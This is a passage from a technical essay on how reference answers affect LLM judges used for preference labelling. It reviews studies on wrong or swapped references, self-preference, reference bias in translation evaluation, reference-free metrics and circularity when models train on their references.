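| Judge and reference | Kappa, single grading | Kappa, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B with human references | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o with its own references | 0.52 | 0.64 |

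The small judge wins when it marks one response at a time but loses when it compares two, though in the pairwise test it still beats GPT-4o without a reference, which scored 0.47. Human references may therefore not be able to replace a strong judge for a developer who wants preference pairs directly from comparisons. Combining human references with a strong judge gave the best results, with GPT-4o at 0.85 and Llama-3.3-70B at 0.87.

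Even with a perfect reference, the reliability of the labels depends on how well the judge uses it. Krumdick and colleagues also tried simple programs that choose whichever answer is more similar to the human reference. ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, reached a kappa of 0.26. In the paper's first version, the best method that compared numerical representations of the texts reached 0.38. The worst language-model judge reached 0.50 with the same references.

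### Correctness matters more than authorship

A human reference might help because it is correct or because of something in the way people write. To find out which, Krumdick and colleagues compared five conditions on the questions where people had marked GPT-4o's answer as correct. One condition used those answers as the references. Another used human references that people had edited to make the final answer wrong while keeping the style. A third used random references from other questions.

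| Reference | Kappa, all | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o had answered all of these questions correctly, so the last column must come from other judges, and the table evidently pools all five judges. In the random row, the overall figure of 0.50 is oddly higher than both of its parts. This can happen if judges accept most answers to easy questions and reject most answers to hard ones, but it makes the overall figure a poor guide to the effect of random references.

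The difference between human references and checked GPT-4o references is not statistically significant, and some of it may come from the markers' use of the human references as their key. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that checking a model's references can be enough, which would save much of the hour it takes to write one. This saves time only on questions the model gets right. GPT-4o failed about 32% of the finance questions and 25% of the corrected MT-Bench ones, and someone would still have to supply correct answers for those.

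A wrong reference was clearly worse than none. Judges who saw one accepted few incorrect responses but rejected many correct ones, as expected if they were following it. More surprisingly, it helped little if the judge could answer the question itself. On questions the judge had answered correctly, a wrong reference still lowered kappa from 0.56 to 0.22.

Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o notice a wrong reference several times, but saw no other judge do so. In one case, the reference swapped the definitions of an annuity, a product that pays a steady income, and an IRA, an American retirement savings account. GPT-4o pointed out the error and marked a correct response from Phi-4 as correct, although it had been told in its prompt that the reference was always right.

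The type of reference also affected self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own responses. On this measure, judges on average accepted their own incorrect responses more often than other models' incorrect responses, with every type of reference. The gap was especially large with no reference or a self-generated one, and a human reference reduced it.

A judge that writes its own references can favour its own answers even without a preference for familiar style, because it uses the same knowledge to write both. If it calculates Abigail's expense as $3,000 in its answer, it will probably put the same figure in its reference, and the two will match. Self-preference also has other causes.

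### Testing judges with swapped references

In the finance study, people made subtle edits to the references. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) made the conflict much more blatant. The researchers gave 13 judges questions with short factual answers from four datasets: Natural Questions, PopQA, SciQ and FreshQA. They then replaced each reference answer with a different entity and tested whether the judges would grade by the new one.

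For a question about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. In a *random swap*, the new reference is any answer of the same type from the same dataset, in this case Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 supplies a believable wrong answer, in this case Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the 13 judges judged it correct when asked directly.

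GPT-4o wrote one candidate answer to agree with the original reference and another to agree with the swapped one. Each judge graded both candidates against both references. A verdict counted as accurate if it accepted the candidate that agreed with the reference in view and rejected the other. Accuracy here thus means obeying the reference, whether or not the reference is true. The *reference-polarity accuracy gap* is the loss of accuracy after the swap:

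$$\mathrm{RPAG}=\mathrm{ACC}^{o}-\mathrm{ACC}^{s}$$

$\mathrm{ACC}^{o}$ is accuracy with the original references and $\mathrm{ACC}^{s}$ is accuracy with the swapped ones. A judge that always follows the reference would have no gap between the two. A judge that ignored the reference and graded from correct knowledge would score nearly 100% before the swap and nearly 0% after it. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%.

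The largest gaps came from random swaps on SciQ, which contains school-level science questions.

| Judge | Original reference (%) | Random swap (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5 | 57.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 41.1 |
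| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 |

### Does capability help?

Lee and colleagues say that all the judges show substantial drops and that greater capacity doesn't remove the problem. Their results support this if capacity means the number of parameters. Qwen-2.5-72B did worse than Qwen-2.5-7B on SciQ, and Qwen-3-30B did worse than Qwen-3-4B. The larger Llama-3.1 did somewhat better than the smaller one, but its gap was still 41 points. A plausible explanation is that larger models know more facts, so they have more knowledge that can conflict with the reference.

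The paper's own figures contradict the claim as a general statement about capability. GPT-5's gap never exceeded 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the non-reasoning version, although both have the same number of parameters. For the smaller Qwen-3-4B, the reasoning version's gap was only slightly lower, at 40.0 points compared with 44.3. Training a model to reason seems to help if the model is large enough, but two Qwen pairs and one GPT model are limited evidence.

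Asking an ordinary model to reason, however, can widen the gap. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, its gap on SciQ's random swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. They read 50 random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had openly overridden the reference. In one, the reference and the candidate both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was incorrect, that the answer should be Shere Khan and that the candidate was therefore wrong.

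Plainer instructions helped more. A prompt that told GPT-4o to grade only by the given reference, and not to use outside knowledge, cut the average gap for random swaps from 36.5 to 24.2 points across the four datasets. For plausible swaps, the average gap fell only from 13.6 to 12.3 points.

### What the judges actually accepted

A breakdown of GPT-4o's verdicts shows that its accuracy of near 50% came neither from random guessing nor from following the reference half the time and its own knowledge the other half. The table below gives the share of answers that each judge accepted on SciQ when the reference was wrong.

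| Judge | Random swap: false answer that matches (%) | Random swap: true answer (%) | Plausible swap: false answer that matches (%) | Plausible swap: true answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 14.5 | 60.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7 | 16.1 | 81.8 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3 | 57.9 | 94.1 | 36.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4 | 25.4 | 97.2 | 5.8 |
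| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 8.2 | 99.8 | 3.6 |

When the reference was absurd, GPT-4o rejected almost every answer, including true ones that didn't match the reference and false ones that did, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted most of the true answers, which suggests it relied more on its own knowledge. GPT-5 followed the reference, accepting nearly every false answer that matched it and rejecting over nine in ten of the true ones.

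Lee and colleagues count GPT-5's behaviour as success, and an examiner should behave the same way when someone else has verified the answer key. But when preference labelling uses unchecked references, this behaviour carries almost all of the references' mistakes into the labels.

The plausible swaps are more worrying in practice, because real reference errors are more likely to be plausible. On SciQ, when the reference was wrong but plausible, all 13 judges accepted the false answer more often than the true one, even though none had considered the swapped answer correct when asked directly.

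### Belief and confidence

Lee and colleagues tested whether beliefs cause the gap by taking questions on which a judge disagreed with the original reference and using the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. The gap nearly disappeared on Natural Questions. They conclude that the judges can apply a reference and fail only when it contradicts their beliefs.

The result is harder to interpret than that, because in this test the judge disagrees with the *original* reference. If disagreement alone caused failures, accuracy should have been lower with the original, and the gap should have been negative. A gap near zero means that the judges applied both references about equally well. They may have held these beliefs weakly, or some of the disagreements may have been slight. For example, the dataset's answer for the word that means separation of church and state is "separationism", and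 GPT-4o's was "secularism".

Other results also suggest that the strength of the judge's belief matters. The gap was much larger when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Models can easily rule out Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but few know enough about an obscure person to be sure. On FreshQA, which sorts questions by how quickly their answers change, the gap was smaller for fast-changing facts than for permanent ones. These comparisons are correlational, because famous people and permanent facts may differ from the others in ways besides the judge's confidence.

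### How often judges override ordinary references

Random swaps create conflicts that would be rare in a real dataset unless a software error paired questions with the wrong references. Judges seem to override ordinary references much less often. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash on answers from a small open model. The check found one error, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about one in six.

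In that error, Gemini-2.5-Flash overrode the reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answered one reading of it, such as who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model replied that the boy and girl in the story have no names, and Gemini-2.5-Flash accepted the reply. This was reasonable, because the reply correctly answers a more obvious reading of the question and the single reference was too narrow.

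Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found more disagreement on material they had built to contain conflicts. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's kappa with human markers was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the human markers. In one example, the model under test was asked whether a toothache can be treated at home and had to answer from a passage that recommended sanding down the decayed tooth and applying motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". The model said yes and repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

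The verdict was a mistake under that task's rules, because the response agreed with the reference and was faithful to the passage. The same verdict would be sensible as a preference label for a chatbot, so whether a judge is wrong to override the reference depends on what the label is meant to measure.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

Krumdick and colleagues' finance study found that wrong references mislead judges, while Lee and colleagues' swap study found that judges often refuse to follow them. Part of the contradiction comes from the scoring. Following a wrong reference counts as a failure in the finance study, which compares verdicts with the truth, but as a success in the swap study, which compares them with the reference. GPT-5 would have done badly in the finance study if it had followed the edited references as faithfully as it followed the swapped ones.

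The references also differed in how easy their errors were to spot. An edited solution to a finance problem keeps its layout, terminology and most of its working, so only an expert may notice the error. A reference that names Joyce John II as the best goalkeeper of a World Cup is absurd to anyone who knows the answer. Plausible swaps are more like the edited solutions, and judges mostly followed them. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of the false answers that matched a plausible swap and 26.8% of those that matched a random one.

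The prompts may also have contributed. The finance study told its judges that the reference was always correct. The swap study used a standard template from OpenAI that calls the reference a "gold target" but doesn't tell the judge to trust the reference over its own knowledge.

The results fit a rough rule that judges tend to follow a wrong reference when it is plausible and they are unsure of the answer, and to resist it when it is implausible and they are sure. The evidence is stronger for plausibility than for certainty, with support from direct comparisons on the same questions and a similar result from a different kind of test. In that test, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore a passage in the prompt. The model was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when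 the contradiction was plausible. But plausibility had no consistent effect when they told models to answer from the passage alone.

The role of certainty is less clear. The results on popularity and fast-changing facts suggest that it matters, but judges in the finance study followed wrong references on questions they had answered correctly, and judges in the swap study followed plausible answers they had rejected when asked directly. Neither study refutes the rule, because a judge can answer correctly once without being sure. A proper test would measure a judge's confidence in each answer and then vary the plausibility of the reference, which neither study did.

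### What each error does to a preference label

Suppose a pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer to Benjamin's question. The label depends on whether the reference is correct, whether the judge believes it and, if the reference is wrong, whether the incorrect answer makes the same mistake.

| Reference | Incorrect answer | Judge's behaviour | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $280 (right) | $295 | follows the reference | correct |
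| $280 (right) | $295 | overrides it, believing the total is $295 | reversed |
| $295 (wrong) | $295 | follows the reference | reversed |
| $295 (wrong) | $115 | follows the reference, so neither answer matches | a tie or a guess |
| $295 (wrong) | $295 | overrides it, knowing the total is $280 | correct |
| $295 (wrong) | $295 | accepts only answers that satisfy both the reference and its own knowledge | a tie or a guess |

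If the judge declares a tie, the developer loses a training pair. A guess is worse, because the pair still enters the training data, with a label based on something else, such as length or position. A reversed label does the most harm. It makes DPO raise the probability of the wrong total relative to the right one, and this happens for every pair in which the judge checks the same mistake against the same reference.

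If a judge always follows the reference, a short calculation gives the share of bad labels. Let $e$ be the share of references that are wrong, and let $s$ be the share of those cases in which the incorrect answer repeats the reference's mistake. The judge reverses those labels and guesses on the rest, where it is wrong half the time. If it labels every pair with a right reference correctly, the error rate is

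$$e\left(s+\frac{1-s}{2}\right)=\frac{e(1+s)}{2}$$

If 10% of the references are wrong, and a response makes the same mistake as the reference in a quarter of those cases, 6.25% of the labels are wrong. If a response always makes the same mistake as the wrong reference, 10% of the labels are wrong.

On the questions with wrong references, this judge's kappa would be zero if $s$ were zero, and negative otherwise. GPT-4o's kappa with its own wrong references was 0.14, with an interval that includes zero. Those references seem to have made its verdicts close to useless, but did not reverse most of them. The incorrect answers in that test usually came from other models, which often make different mistakes from GPT-4o's.

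$s$ is likely to be higher when one model writes the answers, the reference and the verdict. If a model gets Benjamin's total wrong in the same way most of the time, its reference will probably contain that mistake, and so will many of its answers. The judge will mark the correct answers as worse, and training on those labels will make the mistake even more common.

The usual checks on a judge do not catch labels reversed by a wrong reference. Reversing the order of the two answers does not change the verdict, because the reference supports the same answer in both orders. Several judges given the same reference may all produce the same wrong label. Deliberately swapping references shows how closely a judge follows them, but only a check against an independent source can show whether they are right. Verified references are more important with a judge that follows them closely, such as GPT-5,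 because it is less likely to overrule a wrong one.

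## For which tasks is one reference a fair standard?

Even a correct reference can lead to wrong labels if the judge treats harmless differences from it as faults. One reference is a fair standard for a pair of answers when the answer closer to it is also the better one. This depends on both the task and the answers. A reference poem can help a judge reject a reply that isn't a poem, but it is little help in choosing between two good poems.

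### From totals to advice

Benjamin's bill has only one correct total, so comparing totals is fair. Comparing the working is riskier. Suppose a third answer reads: "Ten books at $20 would cost $200. The three history books cost $10 more each and the two philosophy books $25 more each, which adds $30 and $50. The total is $280." This is correct, but it contains none of the reference's three products. A judge that ticks off the reference's steps would give it no marks for working and give full marks for working to Answer B, which has the wrong total of $295, so Answer B would win if the working counted for more than the total.

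Developers can tell the judge to accept any valid method. But then the judge itself has to check unfamiliar methods, which is part of the work the reference was meant to save.

Some instructions include constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. A reference that meets a constraint doesn't show what the constraint is. If the limit is 50 words and the reference has 30, a judge needs the instruction to know that 45 words are acceptable and 55 are not.

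An experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* shows how much this can matter, although it didn't involve references. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses to instructions of this kind and met 84% of the constraints. They then revised their responses to address a judge's complaints. The share of constraints met rose to 88% when the judge had seen the instruction, but fell to 70% when it had seen only the response, because the models changed things that had been right.

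A request for advice can have several equally good answers. Suppose Benjamin asks how to get his bill down to at most $200. The reference suggests buying one copy of the novel instead of five and sharing it, which saves $80 and brings the bill to exactly $200. One answer suggests borrowing the philosophy books from a library, for a bill of $190. Another suggests buying two copies of the novel and sharing them, for a bill of $220. The two-copy answer is much closer to the reference but misses the target, so a judge that looks for similarity could easily choose it over the library answer.

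### Reference summaries as evidence

News summaries also have many acceptable versions, because writers can reasonably choose different facts from the same article. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by Nitish Kumar and two colleagues at the company Hosho, tested how a reference affects a judge that checks such summaries for errors. They used 632 sentences from machine-written summaries in the FRANK dataset, in which people had labelled each sentence as factually correct or not. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the summary along with the article, a human-written reference summary, both or neither, depending on the condition.

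| Shown with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged (%) | Correct sentences flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 | 80 | 0.565 |
| Reference | about 95 | 85 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84 | 31 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93 | 70 | 0.618 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance level. (The 95% in the second row is calculated from the other two figures.) The judge did no better with the reference alone than with neither the reference nor the article. The article alone raised the judge's precision, the share of its complaints that were justified, from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding the reference cut precision to 0.579, which removed 82% of that gain.

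Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged true sentences because the reference summary left out the facts in them. That fits the table, where almost all the added errors are correct sentences that the judge flagged. They also suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they did not test this.

The result was the opposite on questions with one correct answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from the HaluEval dataset, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with a passage of supporting knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of this gain comes from correct answers that repeat the reference, which are easy to mark as correct. But repetition can't explain why the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage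 (85%).

Both results held up in two further runs, but each comes from one dataset and one judge. Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before most of their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the threshold they had set, including both predictions about reference summaries. However, they had already seen some of the related results when they made those two, and the predictions are in a private repository, so outsiders can't check the dates. They added the HaluEval test later and made no prediction for it.

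Shi and colleagues' results on summaries seem to conflict with this, since RefEval raised their judges' accuracy by about 3.5 points on InstruSum. Two differences between the tasks could explain this. InstruSum's instructions ask for a particular kind of summary, which leaves less freedom over what to include. Its judges also chose the better of two summaries, so if both mentioned a fact missing from the reference, it would count against both and shouldn't affect the choice. A judge checking a single summary for errors could wrongly count that fact as one.

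### Human-written references by type of task

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Shi and colleagues later used as one of their five datasets, covers a wider range of tasks, with 11 types. For each of 438 instructions, Lyu and colleagues paired answers from four models with one from the largest Llama 3.1 model, making 1,752 pairs. Four people judged each pair without seeing the human-written reference. So any gain from giving AI judges the reference can't come from people and AI judges sharing an answer key, as it could in Krumdick and colleagues' finance study.

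The table shows how many percentage points the reference added to each judge's agreement with people. The last column is the plain average of the three.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3.1-70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | +8.3 | +4.2 | +8.2 | +6.9 |
| Classification | +5.4 | +5.6 | +2.1 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning over numbers | +3.3 | +0.7 | +7.0 | +3.7 |
| Extraction | +1.5 | +3.1 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
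| Summarisation | +5.7 | +2.5 | −1.1 | +2.4 |
| Combining several documents | +4.8 | −2.0 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| Generation, such as poems | −1.0 | −0.8 | +6.2 | +1.5 |
| Rewriting | +1.5 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Open questions | +4.2 | +1.7 | −3.2 | +0.9 |
| Fact checking | +3.5 | +2.8 | −5.0 | +0.4 |
| Brainstorming | +0.1 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.9 |

The four largest average gains are on tasks where the instruction largely fixes the answer. Brainstorming, where almost any sensible answer is acceptable, ranks last. The order of the tasks in between is less reliable, because each task has only about 160 pairs on average and a change of two or three points for one judge could easily be noise. The fourth judge, the smallest Llama 3.1 model, had an overall agreement with people 1.9 points lower when it was given the reference.

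Fact checking looks out of place, because its answers should be easy to compare with a reference. The reference was useful there, but the judges didn't use it well. A simple program compared numerical representations of the answers with that of the reference and chose the closer answer. It agreed with people on 71.5% of the fact-checking pairs, while the best judge, with or without the reference, agreed on 69.0%.

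Gains on open-ended tasks may also be low simply because a reference can't help much when people disagree about which answer is better. People agreed with one another on 74.3% of the pairs about numbers, but only 62.6% of the brainstorming pairs and 59.5% of the open questions. *HREF* can't tell us whether this explains the low gains or whether a single reference is misleading when there are many good answers.

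Lyu and colleagues also replaced the human references with GPT-4-Turbo's, and agreement was lower for every judge. They take this as evidence that human references are more useful. But nobody had checked the GPT-4-Turbo references, so the difference could be due to errors in them rather than to who wrote them. When Krumdick and colleagues compared human references with checked references from GPT-4o, they found no significant difference.

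### Four correct translations, four different scores

Translation researchers faced this problem long before developers used language models as judges. A sentence usually has many correct translations, but researchers often score a machine translation by comparing it with just one.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether people can ignore the wording of a reference when they judge a translation. They used machine translations of 100 Chinese sentences, each with four professional reference translations. Twenty English speakers, in four groups of five, rated how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Each group used a different set of references. The groups' average scores for the same 100 translations were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74.

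One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you", which is clumsy but right. The group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4, while the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself" gave it 2.0.

Some of the gap between groups could come from stricter raters, so Fomicheva and Specia also compared pairs of raters. Kappa was 0.20 for pairs with the same reference and 0.16 for pairs with different ones, a small but statistically significant difference. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on ordinary material, because they chose the sentences on which an automatic score varied most between references. Ma, Graham and colleagues studied the same question in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2017), so the 2016 result shouldn't be treated as settled.

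If people do have this bias, having them check a judge's labels against the same reference won't reveal it. They need to see the original task, and preferably not the reference. Fomicheva and Specia similarly recommend comparing a translation with its source text.

### More accurate references are not always fairer

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, studied what kind of reference works best. BLEU scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference. The human translators who write references often follow the source sentence's word order, so BLEU rewards systems that do the same and penalises more natural translations.

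To test this, Freitag and colleagues had linguists paraphrase existing German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. They then scored three English-to-German systems against both the original and the paraphrased references. Two of the systems used additional German text in training, which made their output more natural.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, standard references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
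|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the standard references ranked the worst system first, while scoring against the paraphrased ones gave the right order, though by margins of only 0.2 points. A larger test on 22 systems supports the result. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.72 with the standard references to 0.79 with their paraphrases.

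Human raters scored the paraphrases as less accurate than the standard references, at 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100. Freitag and colleagues also built a set from the highest-rated of four references for each sentence. This set scored 95.3 for accuracy, but using it to evaluate the three systems still ranked them wrongly. An excellent answer can therefore be a poor standard for judging other answers if it shares a feature unrelated to quality with some of them.

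Using all four references together didn't solve the problem. Tau was 0.75, lower than with the paraphrases alone. BLEU counts a phrase as a match if it appears in any reference, and most phrases that matched a paraphrase also matched a standard reference, so the old bias remained.

*BLEUBERI* (2025) reports a more favourable result for general chatbot instructions. BLEU with synthetic references agreed with human preferences almost as well as leading reward models did, and agreement improved with more references, especially from stronger models. The results probably differ because Freitag and colleagues compared systems that were close in quality, so a habit shared with the reference could decide their order. Chatbot answers often differ in more obvious ways, such as whether they address the question, and even crude word overlap can detect that.

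A judge model is better than BLEU at recognising a paraphrase, so these figures don't show how large the bias would be in preference labelling. But Fomicheva and Specia's raters could recognise paraphrases too, and the reference still affected their scores.

### Does removing the reference remove the bias?

If one reference is too narrow, it might seem safer to use none. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that this only hides the reference. A reference-free metric $M$ gives a score to any output $y$ for an input $x$. Some output must therefore get the highest score:

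$$g(x)=\arg\max_{y} M(x,y)$$

The output that a reference-free metric scores highest acts as an unstated reference, because other outputs tend to score better the more they resemble it. Deutsch and colleagues tested this on three such metrics, two for translation and one for summaries. They searched for the output that each metric scored highest and used it as the reference in an ordinary similarity measure. The similarity scores of competing systems correlated with the metrics' own scores at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88 on average.

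The unstated reference can be bad. The German word *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover". One of the metrics, Prism-src, scored a translation in which a man "has only one powerful cat" above the human translation, in which he has a hangover. Prism-src scores a translation by the probability its own translation model assigns to it, so it repeats that model's mistakes. Metrics of this kind favour outputs from models similar to their own and can rank them above better human-written text.

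An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that resemblance to Prism-src's own output distorted its ranking of systems. Deutsch and colleagues accept that result but argue that the high correlations still show a bias, even if it did no measurable harm in that case.

These metrics are much simpler than current judge models, which can check facts and follow grading instructions. But *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* hints that judge models have unstated references too. On HaluEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and then mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is only a possible explanation.

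Developers therefore choose between a reference they can read and check and one they can't. Neither is neutral for open-ended tasks, and the one they can check is better only if it is good enough and the judge has instructions to allow for other good answers.

### When answers become better than the reference

Deutsch and colleagues also point out that an output better than the unstated reference is marked down for its improvements because they differ from that reference. The same can happen with a written reference. If training works, the model may eventually write better answers than the reference, and the reference then limits further improvement.

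A simplified model shows how this combines with the problem of multiple good answers. Let $q$ be an answer's quality and $q_r$ the reference's quality. Let $s$ be the size of the answer's harmless differences from the reference, such as a different method or choice of facts. Suppose the judge picks the answer with the smaller squared distance from the reference, $(q-q_r)^2+s^2$. If answer 1 is better than answer 2, the judge picks it only when

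$$s_1^2-s_2^2<(q_1-q_2)(2q_r-q_1-q_2)$$

The better answer loses once its harmless differences from the reference exceed the worse answer's by more than the right-hand side. The table gives the right-hand side for a reference of quality 8.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Tolerance for harmless differences |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | −4 |

In each row, the better answer leads by two points, but the tolerance falls as the answers improve and reaches zero when their average quality equals the reference's. Above that point, the better answer loses unless it resembles the reference more in other ways. The labels therefore become less reliable before the model overtakes the reference, and each reversed label trains the model toward the worse answer.

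Real judges don't calculate distances like this, and a strong one may be able to identify an answer that is better than the reference. How much this affects its label depends on its instructions. GPT-4o, for example, did worse with RefMatch than with no reference, but slightly better with RefEval. If a task has one correct result, such as $280, no answer can be more correct than a reference that gives that result.

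In some fields, models may already give better answers than expert references. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores on HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark of clinical tasks. Answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. If a pipeline used the physicians' answers as gold references, a judge that rewarded similarity to them could mark down many of these systems' best answers.

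The evidence has limits. The Becker's Physician Leadership article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, so the mix isn't typical of clinical questions. The results are also averages, so the physician's answer may still be better on many individual questions.

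The scoring method also matters. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes health evaluations that use rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, written by physicians. A rubric can give credit for something a physician's own answer left out, which is how a model can score higher than the physicians. A rubric may also reward a model for covering more points than a busy doctor would want to read.

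A judge's preference for model answers isn't enough to show that those answers are better. Lyu and colleagues had their four judges compare model answers with the human-written ones, and all four strongly preferred the models'. The researchers think the judges liked the models' style and overlooked qualities such as correctness, since three of the four agreed with people more often when given the human answers as references. But the researchers didn't have people make the same comparison, so some of the model answers may have been better.

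One way to let an answer score higher than the reference is to treat the reference as a minimum, as the *Fin-RATE* prompt does, but the judge then needs another way to check any extra detail.

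## When does training on a reference make the label circular?

A reference can be correct and a fair standard for its task but still be a poor way to assess a model that has trained on it. If a tuned model answers $280, a judge can't tell whether it added up Benjamin's bill or remembered the total. Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer concludes from the label.

The narrowest conclusion is that the answer is correct. $280 is the right total however the model arrived at it, so a correct key marks it correctly even if the model remembered it. A developer may also conclude that the model can add up a bill, and should therefore handle other books and other prices. A remembered total gives no reason to expect that. Or the developer may only want the preference pair to teach the model something. The model then doesn't have to have shown any ability, but the two answers must differ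 in a way that matters, and the label must favour the better one.

The circularity therefore arises when we draw a conclusion from the label. A match with $280 can be good evidence that the answer is right, even if it is circular to use the match as evidence of ability.

### Three kinds of exposure

The trained model's exposure to the reference is the most serious kind, because it can cause the model's answer to match the reference. After instruction tuning on a reference, the model may reproduce all of its text or just its conclusion. Reproducing the conclusion is enough to produce a match when the judge compares totals.

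If only the judge trained on the reference, the model it judges can't be remembering it, so a match is still evidence of ability. The judge already has the reference in its prompt, so earlier training on it should change little if the reference is correct, but could matter more if it is wrong. GPT-4o used its own knowledge when it noticed that a reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and a retirement account. A judge that had trained on the swapped definitions would probably be less likely to notice. Its agreement with the reference also isn't independent confirmation, since the judge's knowledge and the reference may come from the same text.

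The final evaluation comes too late to change any label, but developers usually justify a labelling method by showing that the trained model scores better on it. If that score measures closeness to the same references, it can rise even when the model has only learned to imitate them. The model can learn the references from preference training alone, without instruction tuning on them. For example, a model not trained directly on the reference total can still learn it from labels that always favour $280 over $295.

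The table treats each exposure on its own.

| What has the exposure | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | This answer is correct | Sound if the reference is right | A correct key marks a remembered answer correctly |
| Trained model | The model has the ability | Circular | Memory alone can produce the match |
| Trained model | This pair will teach something | Weakened | Fewer prompts give both a matching and a non-matching answer, and copied mistakes win more often |
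| Judge | This answer is correct | Sound if the reference is right | The reference is in the prompt anyway, but the judge is less likely to catch a mistake in it |
| Judge | The model has the ability | Not circular | The trained model can't remember a text it never trained on |
| Judge | This pair will teach something | Mostly sound | The reference is new to the trained model, but the judge adds less independent knowledge |
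| Final evaluation | This answer is correct | Unaffected | The evaluation comes after the label |
| Final evaluation | The model has the ability | Circular if the final score is the evidence | Preference training has already pushed the model towards these references |
| Final evaluation | This pair will teach something | Circular if the final score is the evidence | The score can rise through imitation alone |

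The model and the judge can also both be trained on the same references, as they were in Shi and colleagues' pipeline. If a reference was wrong, the model was more likely to copy the mistake and the judge was less likely to penalize it. However, the final evaluation did not use these references, which came from DeepSeek-V3. On the benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, OpenAI models compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's. The claim that the models learned something from the pairs is therefore not circular. The same labels would be circular if someone reported how often the tuned model matched its references as a measure of its ability.

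### What a match is worth as evidence of ability

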